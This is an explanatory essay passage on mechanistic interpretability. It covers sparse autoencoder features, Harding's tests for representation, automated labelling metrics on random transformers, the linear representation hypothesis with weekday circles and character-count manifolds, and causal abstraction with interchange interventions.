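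Suppose an image-captioning model has an SAE latent that is usually active on pictures of horses. We can easily run the information test by checking whether the latent's strength predicts which new pictures contain horses.

For the use test, we subtract the latent's contribution from the activations and see whether the captions of horse pictures get worse. If they do, we still have to rule out that we removed something else, such as information about fields or riders. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", where the language model BERT has to fill in the verb. If a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular and BERT stops preferring "waves" to "wave", BERT may have been using that information, or the erasure may also have scrambled information about the sentence's structure. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties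 give the same predictions before and after the intervention. She admits that this is demanding and that researchers will have to relax it.

If the captions don't get worse, the model might still use information about horses, because other directions may carry it too. Harding's test requires removing the information so that no plausible probe can recover it. A latent that fails the use test on its own could be one of several directions that carry the same information.

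*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, discusses a network whose "horse" latent also activates in response to a cow at night. The latent might represent horses and misrepresent the cow as one, or it might correctly represent "a horse or a cow at night". A probe can't settle this, because the second description fits the latent's activity at least as well as the first. A researcher who looks only at correlations might conclude that the latent is polysemantic when in fact the network is sometimes wrong.

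Harding's test gives us a way to choose between the labels. If turning the latent off changes the caption from "a horse in a field" to "a cow in a field", then the rest of the model uses the latent as a sign of a horse, and "horse" is the better label. If the model's captions for such pictures were already split evenly between horses and cows, the wider label would be better. One speaker in the dialogue describes an alternative, which is to ask what training selected the activations *for*. The heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to do so, and this function explains why hearts exist, whereas their thumping noise does not. Similarly, training might have shaped a vector to respond to horses, even if it does so imperfectly. This view is popular among philosophers, but applying it requires evidence about training that interpretability researchers rarely collect.

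Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his own account, arguing that errors play no special role in explaining failure. A map that is right only about highways works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, while an accurate map leads to consistent failure if someone reads it upside down. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also find the condition redundant for identifying beliefs. One can therefore doubt that the possibility of error belongs in a *definition* of representation. But Yetman's examples don't count against the test, since the map with the wrong side streets clearly misrepresents them. The test seems worth running on a latent whichever side is right, because it can distinguish labels that information alone can't.

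Yetman's other objection is that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation should similarly help explain a range of behaviour. If our latent matters for captions but not when the same model answers questions about horses or counts them, Harding could still say that it represents horses in the captioning task. Yetman's conditions are about robust behaviour related to horses in general. Researchers who call something "the horse feature" usually seem to be making the more general claim, which requires more tests than they typically run.

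### Two, four or twenty features

Harding's conditions apply once someone has proposed a property. They don't determine how finely to divide the input into properties in the first place.

Suppose a network classifies pictures as showing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. We study one layer on twenty pictures. The layer represents colour along one axis and shape along another, and the next layer uses both to determine the answer. The pictures also differ in small ways, such as how furry or translucent the object is, and these differences slightly affect the output. How many features does the layer have?

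We could describe the layer with two features (redness and cubeness), four (one for each type of object) or twenty (one for each picture). Two is the obvious answer because the next layer uses redness and cubeness, but all three descriptions can account for the network's answers on the twenty pictures. The distinction between vehicle and content doesn't help us choose, since "red cube" has a vehicle (the corner of the plane where red cubes lie) just as "red" does.

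An SAE may well learn one latent for each of the four types. Suppose that red cubes are at the point $(1,1)$, blue eggs at $(-1,-1)$, and the other two types at the remaining corners. Latents can't have negative strengths, so an SAE that separated colour from shape would need latents for red, blue, cube and egg. If every latent's direction has length one, a red cube activates "red" and "cube" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. With a latent for each type, the same picture activates only "red cube", at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both versions use four latents and reconstruct the corners perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is about 30% lower with a latent for each type. With a much larger dictionary, the SAE might learn one latent per picture, because this would also capture the small differences in fur and translucence.

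Each description is good for something:

- **Two features** describe the computation. They tell us that changing the colour activation alone should turn "red cube" into "blue cube", and they are the best guide to how the network will treat unfamiliar objects.
- **Four features** are useful for testing. Software engineers often divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, and then test each class. If the network's internals differ between the four types but are similar within each, we can check its robustness type by type instead of picture by picture.
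- **Twenty features** only record what happens on each picture, so they say nothing about a twenty-first. But sometimes there is no rule to find. A language model that knows celebrities' birthdays has probably memorised them one by one, and a separate feature for each fact may be the right description.

Which of these are features depends on the definition. If features are computational primitives, the layer has only two important ones. If they are salient properties that a researcher can manipulate, "red" and "red cube" both count. If any function of the input counts, "is picture number seven" is a feature too. Researchers who disagree about how many features a network has may therefore want them for different purposes, and can resolve the disagreement by stating those purposes. Someone who treats the four types as the network's own variables may wrongly predict its behaviour on an object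 that fits none of them.

### How researchers score automatic labels

Defining features as interpretable properties has the practical advantage that researchers can test the definition at scale. An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine, so researchers show a language model text on which a latent is active and ask it for a short explanation, such as "legal language". They then need to know whether the explanation is good.

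In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation*, in which a language model uses the explanation to predict how active the latent will be on each token of some text. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed tests that need less, in which the model only classifies examples. In *detection*, it uses the explanation to identify which passages contain tokens that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model identifies the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers commonly summarise the results as an AUROC, roughly the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above an incorrect one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

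All of these scores measure whether a description of the input predicts the latent's activity. In Harding's terms, they are evidence about information. They don't involve intervening on the network, so a high score is not evidence about whether the network uses that information.

### Latents from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores at least reflect something the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

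- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matrix that produces the logits;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

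Heap and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 100 million tokens. Each had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions and allowed 32 latents to be active at once. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score explanations of them.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for both versions. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents on a smaller model.

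A network that has learned nothing can have latents that are easy to label, probably in part because many of them respond to a single token. Even a random network usually turns the same token into similar activations each time, and "active on the word *the*" is an easy explanation to write and to score. The control removes this similarity by giving the same token a different vector at every occurrence. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't increase in the same way.

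They also suggest a mathematical reason. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, so that $x = Dz$ plus some noise, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$ plus noise. This changes the directions but leaves $z$ as sparse as before, so the same features are still there for an SAE to find. In toy experiments, random MLPs seemed to make their inputs *more* sparse. Heap and colleagues don't know whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of language or add some of their own.

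Some evidence points the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues' results fit this, since their randomised models scored relatively low at small sizes and the gap narrowed in larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare as most concepts in language are, so a random network has less ready-made structure to pass on. Their study covers only one family of models, one text dataset and one labelling model.

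One could also defend the SAEs by arguing that a random network does compute something, even if it only preserves the structure of its input, and that the SAEs describe this computation correctly. Heap and colleagues accept that this view is possible. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, not that SAEs fail to find them.

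I think this defence saves the SAEs at the expense of the definition.

If a feature is any interpretable property that part of the network tracks, then a randomised network has a great many features. This is acceptable if we only want to know what can be read from the activations, but not if we want features to explain behaviour. The information in the randomised models fails Harding's use condition, because they predict text so badly that it supports no successful performance, and removing it could hardly make their output worse. The random transformers therefore suggest that being interpretable isn't enough to make something a feature, and AlphaFold's hypothetical structure suggests that it isn't necessary either.

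## Do features have to be directions?

If a feature is a part of the network, we can ask what kind of part it is. The usual answer is a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network's activations $h(x)$ on an input $x$ are roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \varphi_i.$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is a fixed direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present in the input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions best represent every concept, from a weak version, in which they best represent only some.

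The idea is older than transformers. In some word embeddings (learned vectors for individual words), subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if the space had a gender direction. But according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies in one test collection and under 30% in a larger one.

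### A claim, a definition and an assumption

The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* describes giving up on whether the linear representation hypothesis is true and trying to work out what it means. This is hard partly because researchers use the hypothesis as an empirical claim, a definition of "feature" and an assumption behind their tools.

The empirical claim could be false. A single concept that a network uses but doesn't represent as a direction would refute the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute because it applies to only some features, and any counterexample could be one of the others. The survey therefore recommends making claims about one feature at a time, and specifying the model, the layer, the dataset and how much error to allow.

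Whether a network appears to represent something linearly can depend on which features researchers test for. Researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The first probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but later probes were 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The network did represent the board linearly, though testing only for colour would have suggested otherwise.

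If we instead *define* a feature as a direction, as some papers do, the strong version is true by definition and no experiment can count against it. The useful empirical question is then how much of the network's computation these features can explain.

A researcher who trains an SAE assumes that directions are worth looking for, because an SAE can only return directions. The survey lists more papers that use the hypothesis to justify a method than papers that test it. If the hypothesis fails for some layer, the results of a paper that relied on it are still valid observations, but a nonlinear method might have found more.

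### The case for directions

The evidence for the weak version is good. Linear probes can predict many properties from activations, including sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places. Steering also works. When researchers amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

There is also an argument from the architecture. Each component that reads the residual stream begins by multiplying it by a matrix $W$ (again leaving out normalisation). If the activations are a sum of directions, then

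$$W h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\, W\varphi_i,$$

so each concept makes its own separate contribution to what the next component receives. A neuron whose input weights point along $\varphi_i$ can read the strength of that concept in one step, plus a little interference from overlapping directions. If the network stored the concept in some more complicated form, it might need an extra layer to unpack it. The equation also explains why steering can work on many different prompts, since adding a multiple of $\varphi_i$ changes $Wh$ by the same amount whatever else is in the stream.

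I find this argument plausible, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. The survey calls the idea that networks tend to use retrieval that takes little computation largely speculative. Existing proofs that training encourages linear structure cover only the last layer, where a single matrix converts activations into logits. Yet probes and steering usually work best in the middle of the network (at layer 15 of 28 in one study). In two language models, researchers also found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their CEOs. Pairs that often appear together in the training data seem more likely to have a linear relation. This evidence is compatible with the weak version, but it gives us little reason to extend a finding about one concept to all concepts.

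### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known challenge to the strong version comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allow a feature to have any number of dimensions, so that it assigns a list of numbers, not just one, to each input on which it is active. To exclude mere bundles of simpler features, they call a feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, which satisfy at least one of these conditions:

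- The parts are statistically independent, i.e. $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. We can number the days from Monday = 0 and place day $k$ at $(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7})$:

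| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The coordinates also depend on each other. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

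Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. For the second condition, they look for the line that passes close to the largest share of the points. If the seven days form a perfect heptagon, a line can pass through two of them, or about 29%. This share would be lower if the model also filled in the circle between the days. Mistral 7B seems to do so, because it places "very late on Monday" further towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

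The circle is also useful for computation. To work out what day comes two days after Monday, a model can turn by two sevenths of a circle and land on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions of this kind, and Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly. To test whether it used the circle, they replaced its position on the circle with that of another day and set everything else at that location in the network to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as patching in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions, so finding a circle doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

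This is strong evidence that some models compute with a two-dimensional representation, but much weaker evidence that such representations are common. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of SAE latents in GPT-2 and found few interpretable multidimensional features. They don't know whether few exist or their method misses many.

### What "linear" should mean

Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original statement of the hypothesis had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

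1. *Composition as addition.* The network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
2. *Intensity as scaling.* Making a feature stronger lengthens its vector and doesn't change what it means.

Olah cares mainly about the second claim, that features add and scale. If it is false, researchers have to rethink questions as basic as how to interpret weights, whereas most interpretability methods need only small changes if features can have several dimensions.

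A circle can meet both requirements. Each point on it lies on a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along Tuesday's ray means "more strongly Tuesday", and moving to another ray means a different day. Engels and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. The weekday cluster varied most in overall intensity, so they suggest the full shape may be closer to a cone than a circle. They also accept Olah's distinction and say their paper's title refers only to the number of dimensions.

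Whether the weekday circle is a counterexample depends on how we define a feature. It counts against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against mathematical linearity. If any direction with a stable meaning is a feature, the circle is a collection of seven features if we count only the days, or infinitely many if we count every time in between.

Even the first verdict is open to dispute. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles like the one for months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. If so, the shape alone doesn't show that the network has a two-dimensional unit. But the paper also describes "value-coding" features, which store a coordinate or a trigonometric value along a direction. These are a problem for Olah's version because scaling them changes their content, since a value of 0.5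 represents a different position from a value of 1.0 rather than a fainter version of the same position.

### Counting characters along a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width, starting a new line when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model keeps count of the characters in the current line. A linear probe predicts the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), but this doesn't by itself show that the model represents the count as a single direction.

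A language model that tracks the number of characters in a line doesn't represent that count as a single direction, or at least not only that way. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. Researchers call such a curve a *manifold*, a shape that is locally simple even if it bends through a larger space. Only the count varies along this curve. When the researchers moved the activations from one point on the curve to another, using only these six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line.

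One reason a network would use six dimensions for one number is to keep nearby values distinguishable. If 150 counts lay along a single ray, either the longest vectors would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. A curve can keep them apart without making any vector very long.

Curves also help with computation. To notice the end of a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width, and an attention head compares two vectors by taking their inner product. If both quantities were single numbers, the head would multiply them. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 2,250, while a count of 75 on a 150-character line would score 11,250, even though that line is only half full. With curves, the head can rotate one to line up with the other at a small offset, so that the inner product is largest when only a few characters remain.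 Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this.

They also found ten dictionary features, each active over a range of counts, with two usually active at a time. These ten directions reconstruct the curve well, so one can describe the same representation as ten features or as one manifold. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions legitimate. The features were easier to find, and they led the researchers to the mechanism. But describing the curve as separate features adds what they call a "complexity tax", because a researcher has to follow many interactions between features instead of a single rotation. Finding the manifold requires knowing which quantity to look for, which is easy for character counts but would be hard for most concepts.

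*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) tested whether the curve matters for steering. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, this line reaches about $(0.05, 0.22)$, near the centre of the circle and not close to any day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

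In Llama 3.1 8B, steering around the curve moved probability smoothly from one day to the next, whereas straight-line steering made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the steered outputs strayed from the range of outputs that the model normally produces:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
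| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers fitted the curve to known concepts, which may be why it passes through sensible points. But they also worked backwards, specifying a natural-looking sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was much looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

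These results show that adding a fixed vector is often a poor way to move between related concepts. They don't refute Olah's version of the hypothesis, since every point on the curve could still have its own ray.

### Activations without features

The researchers cited so far agree that activations consist of features but disagree about the shape of those features. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), who was then working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, doubts that activations consist of features. He calls a direction an "atom" and keeps "feature" for what the direction might stand for. He questions the combination of two claims, that all of a network's computation consists of manipulating atoms and that each atom has one meaning that people can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of atoms would completely describe the network.

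One of his objections is that an atom's meaning may not be clear from the texts on which it is active. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but this variable doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had an atom like this, people would have to understand the procedure before they could understand the atom.

His other, deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose we find a representation of the board inside a chess program. To explain how the program chooses a legal move, we still have to explain how it gets from that representation to the move. If the answer is always another representation, the explanation never ends. At some point the system must do something without representing how to do it, and Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers a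 move because a long search favoured it, there may be no representation of that reason inside the program. Smith concludes that circuits may be more basic than features, and that features may sometimes be only a by-product of what circuits do.

The regress argument seems right to me, but it establishes only that *some* of what a network has learned must be in its operations. A defender of directions can accept this and say that the operations are in the weights, while the things they operate on are still features. Smith's examples also show only what is possible, and he says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. He considers the weak version of the linear hypothesis well supported. In a later review of his essay, however, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong.

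If he is right, it matters most for plans to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. A model could pursue a goal without having a feature for it, just as an animal can behave in ways that spread its genes without representing that aim. Failing to find a deception feature would then be much less reassuring, though finding one would still be informative.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who look for mechanisms in the weights, make a different objection. They argue that activations alone can't reveal the units a network computes with, because those units also depend on what the network does with the activations. Suppose two networks are identical up to and including the layer from the previous section, which represents colour along one axis and shape along another. The next layer of one network reads colour and shape separately, while the next layer of the other has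 four neurons that each respond to one type of object. This layer's activations are the same in both networks, so any method that examines only those activations will find the same features in both and be wrong about at least one network.

This objection counts against standard SAEs and against Engels and colleagues' definition, which uses only the statistics of the activations, a limitation they acknowledge. It doesn't count against their interventions, because changing the activations and running the rest of the network tests what the later layers do. So the objection is a good reason not to rely on activations alone, but it doesn't show that studying them is a mistake.

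### The geometry inside a sparse autoencoder

Since an SAE can only add up fixed directions, it needs several latents to represent a circle. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for clusters of latents with similar directions, and found the circle of weekdays this way.

Types of SAE differ in how they decide which latents are active. Each latent gets a score, $a_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, and the rule that turns scores into strengths brings in further assumptions. The rules below are as Barez and colleagues give them, and the assumptions follow from the formulas:

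| Type of SAE | Latent $i$ is active when | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $a_i > 0$ | A flat boundary separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it |
| JumpReLU | $a_i$ exceeds a learned threshold | The same, but a weak signal counts as absence |
| Gated | a second, separate score is positive | The same, but presence and strength need different scores |
| Top-k | $a_i$ is among the $k$ largest scores | Every input needs the same number of latents |
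| Batch top-k | $a_i$ is among the $Bk$ largest scores in a batch of $B$ inputs | Inputs need $k$ latents on average |

Top-k SAEs have trouble when inputs differ in complexity, because they activate the same number of latents, k, on every input. A curved feature that needs two latents at a time, like the character count, takes up two of those k instead of one.

Flat boundaries can't isolate the parts of some other shapes. The survey reports that some recurrent networks (an older architecture that reads a sequence one step at a time) represent a token's position with concentric rings. No flat boundary separates the inner ring from the outer one, so a ReLU latent can't be active on all of the inner ring and none of the outer one. Worse, points on different rings can lie in the same direction from the centre. An SAE would then represent two different positions as weaker and stronger versions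 of the same thing.

An SAE's success in finding directions is therefore only weak evidence that the network's features are directions. Researchers get better evidence by intervening on those directions and observing the effects.

### Disagreements that an experiment could settle

Suppose two researchers agree that a model's activations for the weekdays form a circle, that late Monday lies between Monday and Tuesday, and that rotating the activations around the circle changes the model's answer to match. One calls this a two-dimensional feature and the other calls it a continuous family of one-dimensional features. They predict the same result for every experiment, so they disagree only about vocabulary. They can use whichever description makes the computation easier to follow.

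Other disagreements can be tested. If intensity is scaling, as in Olah's version, doubling the length of a feature's vector should make the network treat the same concept as more strongly present. If the network instead responds as though the concept had changed, Olah's version is false for that feature. Composition as addition fails if two concepts together produce a vector that isn't close to the sum of their separate vectors. If activations between those for Monday and Tuesday occur naturally and mean something in between, a continuous feature is a better description than seven separate ones.

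Smith's view is the hardest to test. In the comments on his essay, he says that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions would be evidence against the strong hypothesis. A commenter asked whether the MLPs in every transformer were already an example, since they apply nonlinear functions, and Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. Defenders can reply that the hypothesis concerns what the MLPs read and write, and allows the steps in between to be nonlinear. Settling this requires saying in advance how good a description in terms of directions has to be, and few researchers have done so.

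An SAE can miss linear structure, so its reconstruction error does not by itself show that some features aren't directions. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second network to predict the part of a language model's activations that an SAE had failed to reconstruct. The network used both linear combinations of the SAE's latents and nonlinear interactions between them, and it reduced the reconstruction error by about 23%. The linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction, so most of what the network recovered was linear structure that the SAE had missed. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE might have learned some of it.

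## Explanation as a faithful account of the network's own steps

One view is that an explanation is right when it describes the steps the network actually takes. An explanation could then be wrong even if it predicts every output and convinces everyone who reads it. It is hard to test whether an explanation meets this standard, because plainly false explanations sometimes pass the usual tests.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

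Researchers in natural language processing had a version of this argument about attention. Papers often presented a model's attention weights as the reason for its answer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected that these weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered. They could also often substitute very different weights and leave the output almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, so the result didn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation".

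In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and an explanation highlights the word "terrible". The explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the one-star rating at the end instead. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that researchers shouldn't measure it by asking people whether an explanation looks right.

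### Explanations that the network already contains

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains something for an explanation to be faithful to. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, so it contains structure that can be described more briefly than by listing its outputs. They regard the network's internal computations as an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. The alternative is to treat the network as an oracle, whose answers we can trust only because of its track record.

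This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires the explanation and the network to produce the same outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires the steps in between to match. On their definition, an explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ over a data distribution to the extent that, at each layer $i$, the activations $s_i$ given by $E$ closely match the model's activations $x_i$.

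Faithfulness to the network's steps is a stronger requirement than behavioural faithfulness, because different procedures can give the same answers. In the name task, Wang and colleagues measured behavioural faithfulness by the share of the logit difference that their circuit kept. Their copying tests on the Name Mover Heads gave evidence about the steps.

The definition doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the network, or by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing that a model is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly. The definition also allows a list of every weight and multiplication, which would match the activations perfectly without helping anyone understand them, so they want explanations that also compress what the network does. Some networks may have memorised their answers or learned a collection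 of unreliable rules of thumb, and a faithful explanation would have to show that.

The explanation "the model removes the repeated name and outputs the other one" doesn't predict any activations, so we can't compare it with the network until someone says which activations correspond to which step.

### Causal abstraction step by step

Causal abstraction provides this correspondence and a way to test it. The basic idea is that a simple causal model describes a network correctly if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a common foundation for methods from patching to sparse autoencoders and steering.

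Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we think it adds the first two before adding the third. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small causal model, called the high-level model. Here it has one intermediate variable, $P = a + b$, and its output is $P + c$.
2. Choose an alignment, which says what part of the network holds each variable. No two variables may share a part.
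3. Pick a base input and a source input. In the high-level model, run the base input but replace $P$ with its value from the source input.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by patching the part aligned with $P$ from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention, and it differs from ordinary patching only in that the high-level model predicts what should happen.
5. Check whether the network's output is the one that the high-level model predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which it is.

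The second step matters because agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

The network normally outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). The source value of $P$ is 9, so after the swap the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the swap had no effect, the output would still be 6, and if the network copied the source's answer, the output would be 15.

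However, 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the part we aligned with $P$ really holds $b + c$, and the network adds $a$ afterwards. The swap then inserts 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds the base value of $a$, which is 1, and the output is 12 again. This happens because each source number is three more than the corresponding base number, so swapping any two of them adds six. Other pairs tell the hypotheses apart:

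| Base | Source | Prediction | Output if the part holds $a+b$ | Output if the part holds $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 7) | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| (3, 4, 1) | (6, 2, 2) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| (0, 7, 2) | (5, 3, 9) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| **IIA** | | | **100%** | **25%** |

Both networks add correctly every time, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can, but only if the researcher chooses pairs of inputs for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs after the intervention.

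### When a variable is spread over several neurons

A network may not have a neuron that holds only $a + b$. Suppose one neuron holds $(a+b) + 2c$, another holds $(a+b) - 2c$, and the output is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. The neurons are at 9 and −3 on our base input, and at 21 and −3 on the source input. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives an output of 15, and doing the same for the second gives 6. Neither matches the prediction.

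But half the sum of the two neurons is $a + b$, and half their difference is $2c$. If we swap the half-sum of 3 for 9 and leave the half-difference at 6, the neurons become 15 and 3, and the output is 11.25 + 0.75 = 12. We have rotated the axes by 45 degrees, made the swap in the rotated axes, and rotated back. A function that redescribes the activations like this is called an alignment map. It has to be invertible so that researchers can turn the result back into activations.

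Researchers don't know the right rotation for a real network in advance, so they learn one. In *distributed alignment search*, they use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that held these intermediate results, but they found the results after rotating the network's activation space. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a redescription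 from some suitable class. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm can therefore depend heavily on which redescriptions are suitable.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if every redescription is allowed. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

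- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

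These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to make certain tokens the most likely, but this seems rare in practice.

The network that computes $b + c$ shows roughly how the argument works. Its activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover $a$, $b$ and $c$ from them, add $a$ and $b$ itself, and output the sum as one of its coordinates. After the swap this coordinate is 9, while the other coordinates still record that $c$ is 3. The map must then turn these coordinates back into activations, and it can produce ones that make the remaining layers output 12, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network therefore passes the test without adding $a$ to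 $b$, since the map does the addition.

Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, because a proof that the maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them. They used a small network that solved the task with two pairs of objects more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear map that could rotate the axes, and a nonlinear map, itself a neural network with ten invertible layers.

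With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, as in earlier work. That result alone would suggest that the intermediate results are easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, however, IIA was close to its maximum at every layer, so where the network appeared to compute something depended on the kind of map the researchers allowed. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

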